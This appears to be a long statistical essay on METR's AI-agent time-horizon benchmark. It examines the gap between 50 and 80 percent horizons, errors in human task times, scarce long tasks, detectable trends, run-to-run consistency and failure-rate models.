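Because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, success at a given length can be defined in two ways. A *typical* horizon requires an 80 percent chance on a task of average difficulty for its length. A *marginal* horizon requires an 80 percent success rate on a task picked at random from those of that length. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance on the typical 20-minute task. Its chance is 97 percent on a task that is easier by 2 on the log-odds scale, and 35 percent on one that is harder by the same amount. If the three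 kinds are equally common, the average is 71 percent. The average falls below 80 percent because an easier task can raise the chance by at most 20 points, while a harder one can lower it by far more. The agent averages 80 percent only on shorter tasks, so its marginal horizon is shorter than its typical horizon. At 50 percent the gains and losses cancel (88, 50 and 12 percent average to 50), so both definitions give the same horizon.

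For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates a typical 80 percent horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of about 0.8 minutes. METR had published 15 minutes. He concluded that METR was reporting something close to the typical horizon and that users should want the marginal one.

Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, replied that Moss was wrong to say METR measures typical tasks. He said METR fits its curve to every run on every task, not to an average difficulty for each task length, so the spread in difficulty makes the slope flatter. In his view, that puts METR's horizon closer to the marginal kind. He compared figures for the latest model in Moss's analysis, which he took to be Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and his marginal horizon was 5, while METR's figure was 42. Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note, agreed that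 METR's method should give a result near the marginal horizon. Moss withdrew his statement, but he doubted that a plain logistic curve can properly average over the spread in difficulty, and suggested that METR's number might be neither typical nor marginal.

Barry had meanwhile built a Bayesian model. Using the marginal definition, it gave 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models, whereas Moss's were shorter than METR's. Barry attributed the increase partly to how he had selected the data, since his 50 percent horizons were often longer too. The disagreement with Moss seems to come from tasks that nobody has completed while being timed. Moss used a single figure for the spread in difficulty across all tasks, including those whose human times METR's staff had only estimated. Errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty, which inflates the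 spread and shortens the marginal horizon. Barry treated timed and estimated tasks separately and defined the horizon on timed tasks alone. Moss agreed that this would explain shorter horizons in his own model.

The factor of ten therefore looks more like a result of how Moss treats estimated times than an error in METR's figures. His definition, which Barry and Nguyen and Fithian also use, is the right one for someone choosing a task at random. Moss himself calls the difference a level shift. The spread in his model is the same for all AI models, so changing the definition multiplies every gap ratio by roughly the same amount and has little effect on whether the gap is narrowing.

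That would stop being true if the spread grew with task length. There is reason to expect this, at least in the data, because METR estimated rather than measured the human times for most of its longest tasks. As agents' 50 percent horizons reach those lengths, the extra error in the estimates would flatten the agents' curves and widen the gap between the two horizons, even if the agents were as reliable as before.

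### Errors in the human times

METR found that about 80 percent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80 percent of staff estimates fall within a factor of 4. If METR records 20 minutes for a task that takes people three hours, an agent that fails the task appears to have failed an easy one. Underestimates like this lower the 80 percent horizon. Among the longest tasks in the suite, overestimates are more common, and they raise the 50 percent horizon of the strongest agents.

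METR's simplest check was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent and affected their 80 percent horizons less, which narrowed the gap slightly. METR also applied the noise correction from its March note to several of the curves.

| Claude Opus 4.6, after noise correction | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Gap ratio (arithmetic) | Ratio before correction |
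|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| The same, with a 99.5 percent ceiling | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Before the noise correction, the choice of curve changes the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon by a factor of two, but afterwards all four curves give a ratio between 5 and 6. The shared-slope result hardly changes, which suggests that sharing the slope had already corrected for much of the noise. But the correction would lower the ratios of older models as well. METR found that noise shortens 80 percent horizons consistently across models, perhaps by 20 percent, but had no substantial effect on 50 percent horizons before Opus 4.5. Raising the 80 percent horizons by a fifth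 would lower Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio from 6.0 to about 5 and o3's from 5.0 to about 4.2. On METR's headline curve, Opus 4.6 would still have a somewhat wider gap than either, but the difference would be far smaller than the uncertainty in the correction.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 29 November 2026) estimated how uncertainty in human task times affects the horizons and doubling times. It accounted for failed attempts, tasks that no person had completed, and the small number of timed attempts. Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. The confidence intervals widened by 14 percent.

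The post's summary gives no separate result for the 80 percent horizon, so it doesn't directly test the gap. An error that multiplied every human time by 2.3 would leave the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon unchanged. The correction for failed attempts might change that ratio, because people probably fail long tasks more often, so the correction could raise the 50 percent horizon more. For example, if an agent's 50 percent horizon rose by 47 percent and its 80 percent horizon by 28 percent, a ratio of 5 would become 5.7.

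Doubling times that are stable to within 10 percent are also too imprecise for comparing the two trends. If both horizons double every 130 days and a change in the human times shortens only the 80 percent horizon's doubling time by 10 percent, to 117 days, the gap ratio goes from constant to falling by 19 percent a year. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster and make long tasks look shorter than they are. The public data can't rule out this bias, which could change the doubling time itself. As agents improve, it would lower the measured 50 percent horizon more than the 80 percent one, so the published figures could show the gap narrowing faster, or widening more slowly, than it really is.

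## What so few models and long tasks can show

A better curve cannot make up for having so little data. On each of METR's two suites, the comparison of the 50 and 80 percent horizons relies on sixteen frontier models and few tasks near the length where the newest models start to fail.

TH1.0 has seven frontier models from before o1-preview, the first reasoning model METR measured, and nine from o1-preview onward. TH1.1 has four before it and twelve from it onward. Those twelve include the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. Of the seven early models on TH1.0, only GPT-3.5 has 80 and 50 percent horizons precise enough to give a single ratio rather than a range.

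The tasks are also unevenly spread across lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original data, six of them longer than two hours. On that suite, every frontier model from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 percent horizon between one and four hours. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 82 take less than four minutes and 31 take eight hours or more. Only 5 take sixteen hours or more, and none takes over 30.

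Human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, which are the scarcest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of the tasks in TH1.1, about 66, have no valid human timing and rely on an expert's estimate. By METR's count, 26 of these are tasks of eight hours or more. These figures imply that about one in five of the shorter tasks has an estimated time, compared with five in six of the long ones.

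### The 50 percent horizon is now the weaker measurement

For older models, the 80 percent horizon was harder to measure than the 50 percent horizon. GPT-4's 80 percent horizon on TH1.1 was 37 seconds, which falls in the empty range between METR's 30-second tasks and most of its longer ones. Its 50 percent horizon was three and a half minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon is harder to measure because it is 12 hours, and few tasks are longer than that. Its 80 percent horizon is 70 minutes, and there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer.

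METR's 95 percent intervals for the 50 percent horizon reflect this. The TH1.1 figures below come from METR's January list, except those for Opus 4.6, which come from Lee. The January list gives no intervals for the 80 percent horizon.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
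| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h | 13 |

The suite measures time horizons best at about two hours and less well when they are shorter or longer. On TH1.0, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours, a factor of 11.5, and adding long tasks narrowed it a lot. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon too long for the enlarged suite to measure well. METR (2026) described that suite as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report. The only estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound of 16 hours.

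These intervals may also be too narrow, because they assume a logistic curve. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* re-estimated the 50 percent horizons with local fits. The overall trend held, but the intervals were somewhat wider, because a local fit doesn't use tasks far from the 50 percent point to locate it, as a logistic fit does.

The gap ratio is only as reliable as the less precisely measured of its two horizons. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon from 14 and a half hours to something like 8 or 20. If the 80 percent horizon stayed at the 63 minutes METR published at the time, the ratio would be anywhere from 7.6 to 19. The same task would also move the 80 percent horizon, but only slightly, because far more tasks are near that length. In METR's note on limitations, the author wrote that he had no idea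 whether Opus 4.5's true 50 percent horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, which gives a ratio of 8 or 14 on TH1.0.

The error is also lopsided. Opus 4.6's interval extends a factor of 2.4 below the estimate and a factor of 5.5 above it, so a chance overestimate can inflate the ratio much more than an underestimate can shrink it. This affects only the newest models, which are at the end of the trend line, where a single point has the most influence.

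The choice of curve still affects the 80 percent horizon more than the 50 percent horizon. But changing the curve tends to shift the horizons of many models in the same direction, which affects a trend less than an error specific to the latest one or two models.

### How large a change would show up

The size of the smallest visible change follows from three quantities, which are the number of models, how far each model's ratio strays from the trend, and how widely the release dates are spread. Suppose twelve models come out at even intervals over 2.2 years, and the base-2 logarithm of each model's gap ratio strays from the trend by about 0.5, which is a factor of 1.4. The standard error of the fitted slope is then:

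standard error = scatter ÷ (√number of models × standard deviation of the release dates)

Dates spread evenly over 2.2 years have a standard deviation of 2.2 ÷ √12, or 0.635 years. The standard error is 0.5 ÷ (3.46 × 0.635), or 0.227 doublings a year. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times that in each direction, which is about 0.45 doublings a year, or 0.98 doublings over the full 2.2 years. Data from twelve such models could not distinguish a constant ratio from one that had almost doubled or halved.

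Waiting longer would not help by itself. If the same twelve models were spread over four years, the uncertainty in the yearly change would fall, but the uncertainty in the total change over the period would still be 0.98 doublings.

For the eleven frontier models from o1-preview to Opus 4.6, the actual scatter of the ratios around their trend line is 0.43, slightly less than 0.5 (calculated with Opus 4.6 at its February value, as in the earlier fits). At that scatter, twelve evenly spaced models can reveal a change of about 1.8 times or more. Without Opus 4.6, the scatter falls to 0.29.

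A real change has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size for a four-in-five chance of detecting it, so an interval of the right width is not enough for reliable detection. The table gives the approximate number of evenly spaced models needed for that chance.

| Fall in the gap ratio over the whole period | Models needed, scatter 0.43 (arithmetic) | Models needed, scatter 0.29 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
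| By half, such as 6 to 3 | 18 | 8 |
| By a third, 6 to 4 | 50 | 23 |
| By a quarter, 6 to 4.5 | 100 | 46 |
| By a tenth, 6 to 5.4 | 750 | 340 |

The last row shows the narrowing over six years implied by the doubling times that Kwa and colleagues report. Checking it would take 340 frontier models, more than anyone will ever have.

Comparing averages before and after o1-preview is not much easier. With four models in one group and twelve in the other, the average ratios on TH1.1 would have to differ by a factor of about 1.4 to be distinguishable from a scatter of 0.43.

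### What leaving out one model does

The trend in the ratio depends heavily on two of the eleven models. Each row below shows the line refitted on TH1.1 with a different selection of models.

| Models in the fit | Change in gap ratio per year (arithmetic) | 95 percent interval (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven frontier models, o1-preview to Opus 4.6 | +12% | −26% to +70% |
| Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | +30% | −15% to +97% |
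| Without Claude Opus 4.6 | −8% | −32% to +26% |
| Without any one of the other nine | +9% to +18% | – |
| The eleven plus Mythos Preview, 50 percent horizon of 16 h | +2% | −30% to +50% |
| The eleven plus Mythos Preview, 50 percent horizon of 32 h | +20% | −17% to +73% |

As in the earlier fits, whether the gap appears to widen or narrow depends on including Opus 4.6. Removing the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an early point with a ratio of about 10, more than doubles the apparent widening.

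The rows for Mythos Preview use METR's more exact 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes instead of Naam's rounded four hours. With four hours, the 2 percent rise becomes a 3 percent fall. The more exact figure also raises the ratio at the 16-hour floor from 4.0 to 5.2, so the gap for Mythos Preview looks normal rather than the narrowest on TH1.1.

Models that never set a record can also be counted, because the ratio can be measured for any model with both horizons. Since o1-preview, METR has published both horizons on TH1.1 for five more such models, including two from March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 50 percent horizon of 5 hours 50 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. GPT-5.4 has horizons of 5 hours 42 minutes and 54 minutes, a ratio of 6.3. With Mythos Preview at its floor, the ratio falls 3 percent a year across all seventeen models, with an interval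 from −29 to +32 percent.

Over the 19 months from o1-preview to Mythos Preview, that interval corresponds to a total change in the ratio of between a 41 percent fall and a 55 percent rise. The ratio could therefore have fallen by a third or risen by half since September 2024, but a halving is just outside the interval. A longer 50 percent horizon for Mythos Preview would put a halving further outside it.

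### Shared tasks, shared developers and missing models

All of these intervals are too narrow because they treat each model as independent evidence. All the models on TH1.1 attempt the same tasks, so a mistake about the long tasks would affect the strongest models together. A mistake that raised the ratios of the three newest frontier models by 0.5 doublings each would add about 20 percent a year to the trend (arithmetic) and would not be visible in the scatter around the line.

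Of the twelve frontier models since o1-preview, six come from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Successive models from one company probably share training data and methods, so they are not fully independent data points. The median ratio is 6.3 for the OpenAI models and at least 7.6 for Anthropic's. The last two record-holders are both Anthropic's, so part of any recent widening could come from the change in which company holds the record. Among the six OpenAI models alone, the ratio rises about 5 percent a year, which is close to flat.

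Some models are missing from the data because METR has limited staff time, but the suite's ceiling also makes the strongest models the most likely to have incomplete results. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026, has a published 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 18 minutes but no 80 percent horizon, so it has no gap ratio. Barry points out that METR's result for Mythos Preview comes from an early checkpoint, a version saved before training had finished, which seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April. The last point on the line therefore combines the early version's result with the later version's launch date.

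### Training for the few long tasks

A small set of long tasks is easier to train for, deliberately or not. *How to game the METR plot* argues this from the published description of HCAST, the source of most of METR's tasks. The description lists the topic of each task in order of length, and most of the tasks between an hour and a half and three and a half hours long are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises. A company that wanted a longer horizon could buy or generate training problems on the same topics. The post doesn't accuse any company of doing so, and suggests that companies have other reasons to train on this kind of work. OpenAI, for example, has openly aimed its Codex models at it.

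Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The author suspects this is because Anthropic may have held back on training a skill that also helps attackers. If so, Anthropic's policy on one subject lowered both of the model's published horizons.

Small changes in overall score correspond to large changes in time horizon at this end of the scale. A commenter on the post noted that Opus 4.5 scored about 75 percent across METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70 percent, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was twice as long. On a suite of 170 tasks, that five-point difference is eight or nine tasks.

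A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated horizon. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while for most other models the difference is 5 to 10 percent. All five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1 are public, as are 28 of the 157 from HCAST and one of the 66 shortest. METR's March note compares Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not already mastered. On four RE-Bench tasks, each counted as eight hours, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 100, 100, 86 and 100 percent.

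Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, which is what RE-Bench contains. That may well be right, but the reason hardly matters for the gap ratio, because real skill at one type of long task, training on similar problems and luck would all lengthen the 50 percent horizon and do little for the 80 percent one, which depends on tasks of about an hour. Training on one-hour tasks would mainly lengthen the 80 percent horizon and make the gap look narrower. Neither change would mean that the agent had become more or less dependable on work in general.

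Keeping tasks secret only partly solves this. According to METR's note on limitations, any task a program can grade can also be used to train models, so a benchmark would have to be more realistic than AI companies' own training environments to avoid overestimating real-world performance.

### What would settle a halving

The main obstacle is that, from Opus 4.6 onward, the task suite can no longer measure the 50 percent horizon well, so further models would add points with much larger errors than 0.43. The number of models is a smaller obstacle. METR published both horizons for seventeen models in 19 months, and about eighteen evenly spaced ones would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving of the gap.

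Fixing that requires tasks longer than an agent's 50 percent horizon. A success curve is symmetrical around its 50 percent point on a logarithmic scale, so an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and a gap ratio of 5 succeeds on 20 percent of 80-hour tasks. Locating its 50 percent point as well as o3's was once located with this suite would require many tasks between 16 and 80 hours. TH1.1 has about 17 tasks for each doubling of human time between four minutes and eight hours. The same density from 16 to 80 hours works out to about 39 tasks, and the suite has five.

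Timing people on long tasks would be expensive. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs. Nguyen and Fithian say each task usually gets about four attempts. At $50 an hour, four attempts at each of 34 more tasks averaging 40 hours would cost about $270,000.

METR could save the money by estimating the human times, as it did for most of its current long tasks, but the estimates would be less precise. According to its March note, a staff estimate is typically off by a factor of nearly three, and the average of four successful timed attempts by a factor of about 1.5. If most of the human times for the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added are estimates, the new suite can measure longer horizons but will still have the noise that flattens the strongest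 agents' curves.

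## Whether reasoning training made agents more consistent

More long tasks and better measurements of human completion times would make the gap ratio more precise, but wouldn't explain why an agent's 80 percent horizon falls so far short of its 50 percent horizon. The agent might succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others (run-to-run variation), or it might reliably solve some tasks of a given length and reliably fail others (unevenness between tasks). Reasoning training could reduce one of these without changing the other.

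### Two agents with the same success curve

Suppose two agents both have a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. One, the erratic agent, is equally likely to succeed on every task of a given length, so each attempt at any 60-minute task has a 50 percent chance of success. The other, the uneven agent, always solves the same half of the 60-minute tasks and always fails the rest. METR would fit the same curve to both, with an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes and a gap ratio of 5.

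Researchers use two measures when they test agents with repeated attempts at the same task. Pass^k is the probability that all k separate attempts succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does.

| | Erratic agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a 60-minute task succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Four attempts at it all succeed (pass^4) | 6% | 50% |
| At least one of the four succeeds (pass@4) | 94% | 50% |
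| One attempt at a 12-minute task succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| Four attempts at it all succeed (pass^4) | 41% | 80% |
| Human time at which pass^4 is 50 percent | 9 min | 60 min |

The last row follows from the formula for the curve. To have an even chance of four successes in a row, the erratic agent needs an 84.1 percent chance of success on each attempt, because 0.841 to the fourth power is 0.5. That is 1.67 in log-odds. The agent's log-odds rise by its slope, 0.6, each time the task length halves, so they reach 1.67 at 2.8 halvings below 60 minutes.

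A user who can check the results could run the erratic agent four times on an hour-long task and would nearly always get at least one good answer. Running the uneven agent again wastes money, so its user needs to find out which tasks it can do.

Since the two agents have identical gap ratios, the ratio can't measure consistency. If a company trained the erratic agent until it behaved exactly like the uneven one, the horizon for four successes in a row would grow from 9 minutes to an hour, but neither of METR's published horizons would change. The ratio can also change while consistency stays the same, for example when errors in the human times flatten the curve.

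### What METR's repeated runs show

Real agents on METR's tasks fall between these two, and closer to the uneven one. METR found that GPT-5 got the same result in every run on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six runs would have agreed on only about 3 percent of tasks. But the tasks that GPT-5 always solved probably include some that it would occasionally fail, because an agent with a 90 percent chance of solving a task would still succeed in all six runs 53 percent of the time.

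The same pattern holds for other models. Nguyen and Fithian looked at every set of runs that one AI model made at one task and found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of sets. If the runs had been independent, with success rates taken from the fitted curves, this would have happened in about 60 percent of sets. Even that figure is high because most tasks are much too easy or much too hard for any given model.

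Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model accounts for task difficulty and each AI's ability, but they still had to add a correlation between an AI's runs on the same task. Two equally able AI models can differ on a task, with one reliably solving it and the other reliably failing. They used one correlation for all 26 AI models, so their fit can't show whether reasoning models are more consistent across runs than earlier models.

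Zhao reports results from an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's public runs to fit curves for the chance of succeeding four times out of four (pass^4). Averaged over the models, the 50 percent horizon for pass^4 was 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon on TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1. For the uneven agent above, the two horizons would be equal, and for the erratic one, the pass^4 horizon would be 6.8 times shorter.

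Zhao made a similar calculation for pairs of runs, fitting one curve per model for the chance that a single run succeeds and another for the chance that two runs at the same task both succeed. His estimates give the gap ratio and the share of tasks at the 50 percent horizon on which two runs would both succeed. That share would be 25 percent for the erratic agent and 50 percent for the uneven one.

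| Model, TH1.1 | Gap ratio in Zhao's fit (arithmetic) | Two runs both succeed, tasks at the 50 percent horizon (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.3 | 41% |
| o3 | 4.6 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.9 | 39% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.0 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 44% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.4 | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | 44% |

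The gap ratios differ from METR's because Zhao fitted the curves his own way. Opus 4.6 has twice the gap ratio of o3, yet two runs of Opus 4.6 agree at least as often as two runs of o3. The wide gaps of early 2026 therefore seem to come from unevenness between tasks or from errors in the human times, which look the same in this data, rather than from more erratic runs. The figures in the last column are too close together to rank the models. With the slope held fixed, Zhao's intervals run from 37 to 46 percent for o3 and from 40 to 47 percent for Opus 4.6.

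Runs could also agree because of a shared problem, such as a server fault that spoils every run launched the same afternoon. Zhao found that pairs of runs started close together agreed no more than pairs started in separate batches. But his test is weak, detecting a modest real effect in only 5 to 13 percent of simulations.

### The dispute over failure rates

Other researchers hoped to learn how agents fail from the shape of the success curve alone. Ord's 2025 half-life model assumes a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Ord explained this by treating a task as a chain of subtasks in which any failure ruins the whole, so success falls exponentially with length. A good fit would then suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

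People did not fit the model of a constant failure rate. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate then predicts 25 percent at three hours and about 6 percent at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may mix strong and weak workers, each with a constant failure rate. Strong workers would then account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the group's curve would fall more slowly than any one person's.

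In early 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, which have an extra parameter called the shape. A shape of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a shape below 1 means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The shape was below 1 for every AI model. According to Ord, the estimates cluster around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant failure rate.

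The shape also determines the gap ratio, which on a Weibull curve is 3.1 raised to the power of 1 ÷ shape. A shape of 0.6 works out to a ratio of 6.6, and the human shape to about 21. Ord observes that the models improved through a lower failure rate at every stage of a task while the shape hardly changed, which means the gap ratio stayed roughly constant. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him because its long 50 percent horizon and ordinary 80 percent horizon should have given it a more human shape, but its shape was about the same as that of the other agents, and he suspected noise.

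The people METR timed also have a wide gap on METR's kind of curve. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives their 50 percent horizon as 98 minutes and their slope as 0.38. Those figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 8 minutes and a gap ratio of 12.5, wider than METR's corrected figure for any frontier model in 2025 or 2026. GPT-5 was more reliable than these people on tasks of up to about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones. The post treated Opus 4.5, with a slope of 0.40, as having nearly caught up with people, although its gap ratio was the largest of any frontier model up to then.

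The slope of an agent's curve therefore doesn't show whether the agent is careless or as reliable as a human. The human curve is a poor standard in any case, since METR's workers sometimes gave up early. To test how much this matters, the post assumed that well-motivated people would finish half of the 16-hour tasks instead of the 22 percent that the fitted curve predicts. The task length up to which Opus 4.5 is more reliable than people then drops from a meaningless 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes. Each curve also pools many people who did not each repeat the same tasks, so it can't show whether a given person would succeed at the same task twice.

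### Why repeated runs help

Zhao's preprint of November 2026 shows that failure rates cannot be inferred from the curve. A logistic curve with a gap ratio above 4 is compatible with a risk of failure that stays constant, falls or rises within each task, so METR could not rule out any of the three, however precisely it measured the curve.

Repeated runs add the missing information. In Zhao's model, the risk that an agent has run up by the end of a task is a difficulty factor for that task multiplied by its length raised to a power, k. A power of 1 means a constant failure rate and a higher power means one that rises. Two independent runs at a task face twice the total risk of one run, so the chance that both succeed equals the chance that one run would succeed at a task somewhat longer:

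chance of two successes at length t = chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t

If the failure rate is constant, the two-success curve is the single-run curve shifted by exactly one doubling of task length. An agent is then as likely to succeed on both of two runs at a one-hour task as on a single run at a two-hour task. The shift is larger if the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, and smaller if it rises.

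Zhao estimated the shift from METR's run data in hundreds of variations, changing which tasks, runs and weights he used. The 95 percent interval never lay wholly above one doubling, so he found no evidence of a falling risk. On TH1.0, the intervals for the five strongest models all lay wholly below one doubling, even when he used only pairs of runs from different batches, which points to a rising risk. The evidence from TH1.1 is less clear. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below one doubling in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

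The result depends on four assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

- Runs at the same task are independent. Anything that makes them alike, such as shared server faults, would make the risk appear to rise.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- The logistic curve is the right shape for single runs.
- A task that takes a person an hour carries the same risks as the first hour of a longer task. METR never observes one task at two lengths, so nothing in its data can test this.

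Without the last assumption, a shift of less than one doubling means only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. It therefore doesn't justify Ord's retraction or the opposite claim that agents get worse as they work through a task. Settling the question would require having agents repeatedly attempt tasks of several lengths.

A LessWrong post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, instead of using risk per minute. It reports that this explains the data about as well. In this account, longer tasks are harder, but failures don't accumulate over time. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of h succeeds at a task of length t with probability h ÷ (h + t). It follows that its 80 percent horizon is exactly a quarter of its 50 percent horizon.

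Observing single steps directly would help, but the best available example is weak. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) ran nine models through 10,664 synthetic sequences of dependent steps, such as updating account balances, and found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last. This doesn't establish that the risk of a first error rises during a run. Agents rarely recovered after a first error, so the later steps include many runs that had already gone wrong, and accuracy would fall even if that risk were constant. The models were also older or smaller, and none was a frontier reasoning model.

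### Gap ratios before and after o1

Although the gap ratio can't measure consistency, a sudden drop in it when reasoning models appeared would at least be suggestive. There was none. In the comments on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, one reader listed the ratios of twelve OpenAI models on TH1.0:

| | Models and gap ratios | Median (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Before o1 | GPT-3.5 3.5, GPT-4 5.5, GPT-4 (November) 5.9, GPT-4 (January) 4.5, GPT-4 Turbo 4.3, GPT-4o 5.5 | 5.0 |
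| From o1-preview on | o1-preview 4.8, o1 6.8, o3 4.4, o4-mini 4.9, GPT-5 5.2, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 5.4 | 5.1 |

The geometric mean is 8 percent higher for the reasoning models, with a 95 percent interval from 14 percent lower to 36 percent higher (arithmetic). The reader found no consistent trend. The post's author replied that a regression on METR's own slopes showed OpenAI's curves flattening over time, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.04, but also called the trend quite noisy. Flatter curves mean a wider gap, so this trend would not show the 80 percent horizon catching up. On TH1.1, the median is roughly 6.4 for the five frontier models without reasoning training and 6.3 for the reasoning models up to Opus 4.6 (arithmetic).

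Reasoning training did not have a uniform effect on the gap, even in two pairs of models that come closer to a controlled comparison. Each pair comes from one company, and its models are only months apart. On TH1.0, the gap narrowed from the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, because the 80 percent horizon roughly tripled while the 50 percent horizon less than doubled. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. From V3 to the May 2025 version of R1, the gap widened because the 50 percent horizon nearly doubled while the 80 percent horizon hardly moved.

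Agreement between runs is slightly more encouraging. In Zhao's main analysis of TH1.1, requiring two successes shortened the 50 percent horizon by a median factor of about 1.4 for the ten strongest models, all of them reasoning models, and about 1.6 (arithmetic) for all twenty models, including the older ones. On Zhao's chart, models with longer horizons had better agreement between runs. He declines to interpret this, because a strong model's 50 percent point falls in a different part of the task suite from a weaker model's, and that alone might change the estimate.

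### What reinforcement learning should do

In the usual training of reasoning models, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The training signal from a problem depends on how much the results vary, so problems that the model always solves or never solves provide none. With a success rate of p, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. This kind of training should therefore mostly help models usually solve problems that they previously solved only sometimes.

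Training that makes an agent more consistent can narrow or widen the gap, depending on which tasks the agent solves only sometimes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of 12-minute tasks and 50 percent of 60-minute tasks, so its 50 percent horizon is 5 times its 80 percent horizon. Suppose also that it solves 30 percent of the 60-minute tasks only half the time, and that training makes it solve them every time. Its success rate at 60 minutes rises to 65 percent. If the same is true of 30 percent of the 12-minute tasks, its success rate there rises to 95 percent, and a curve through the two new points gives a ratio of 2.6. If it instead fails the same 20 percent of 12-minute tasks every time, its success rate there stays at 80 percent and the ratio rises to 18.

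Experiments support the general account, at least for mathematics. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared models before and after this training using pass@k. A model that succeeds more often on one attempt may only have become more consistent, but a model with new abilities should also solve problems that the original model fails however many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models' lines of reasoning were all already present in the original models. In their tests, training made success more likely on each attempt but slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all.

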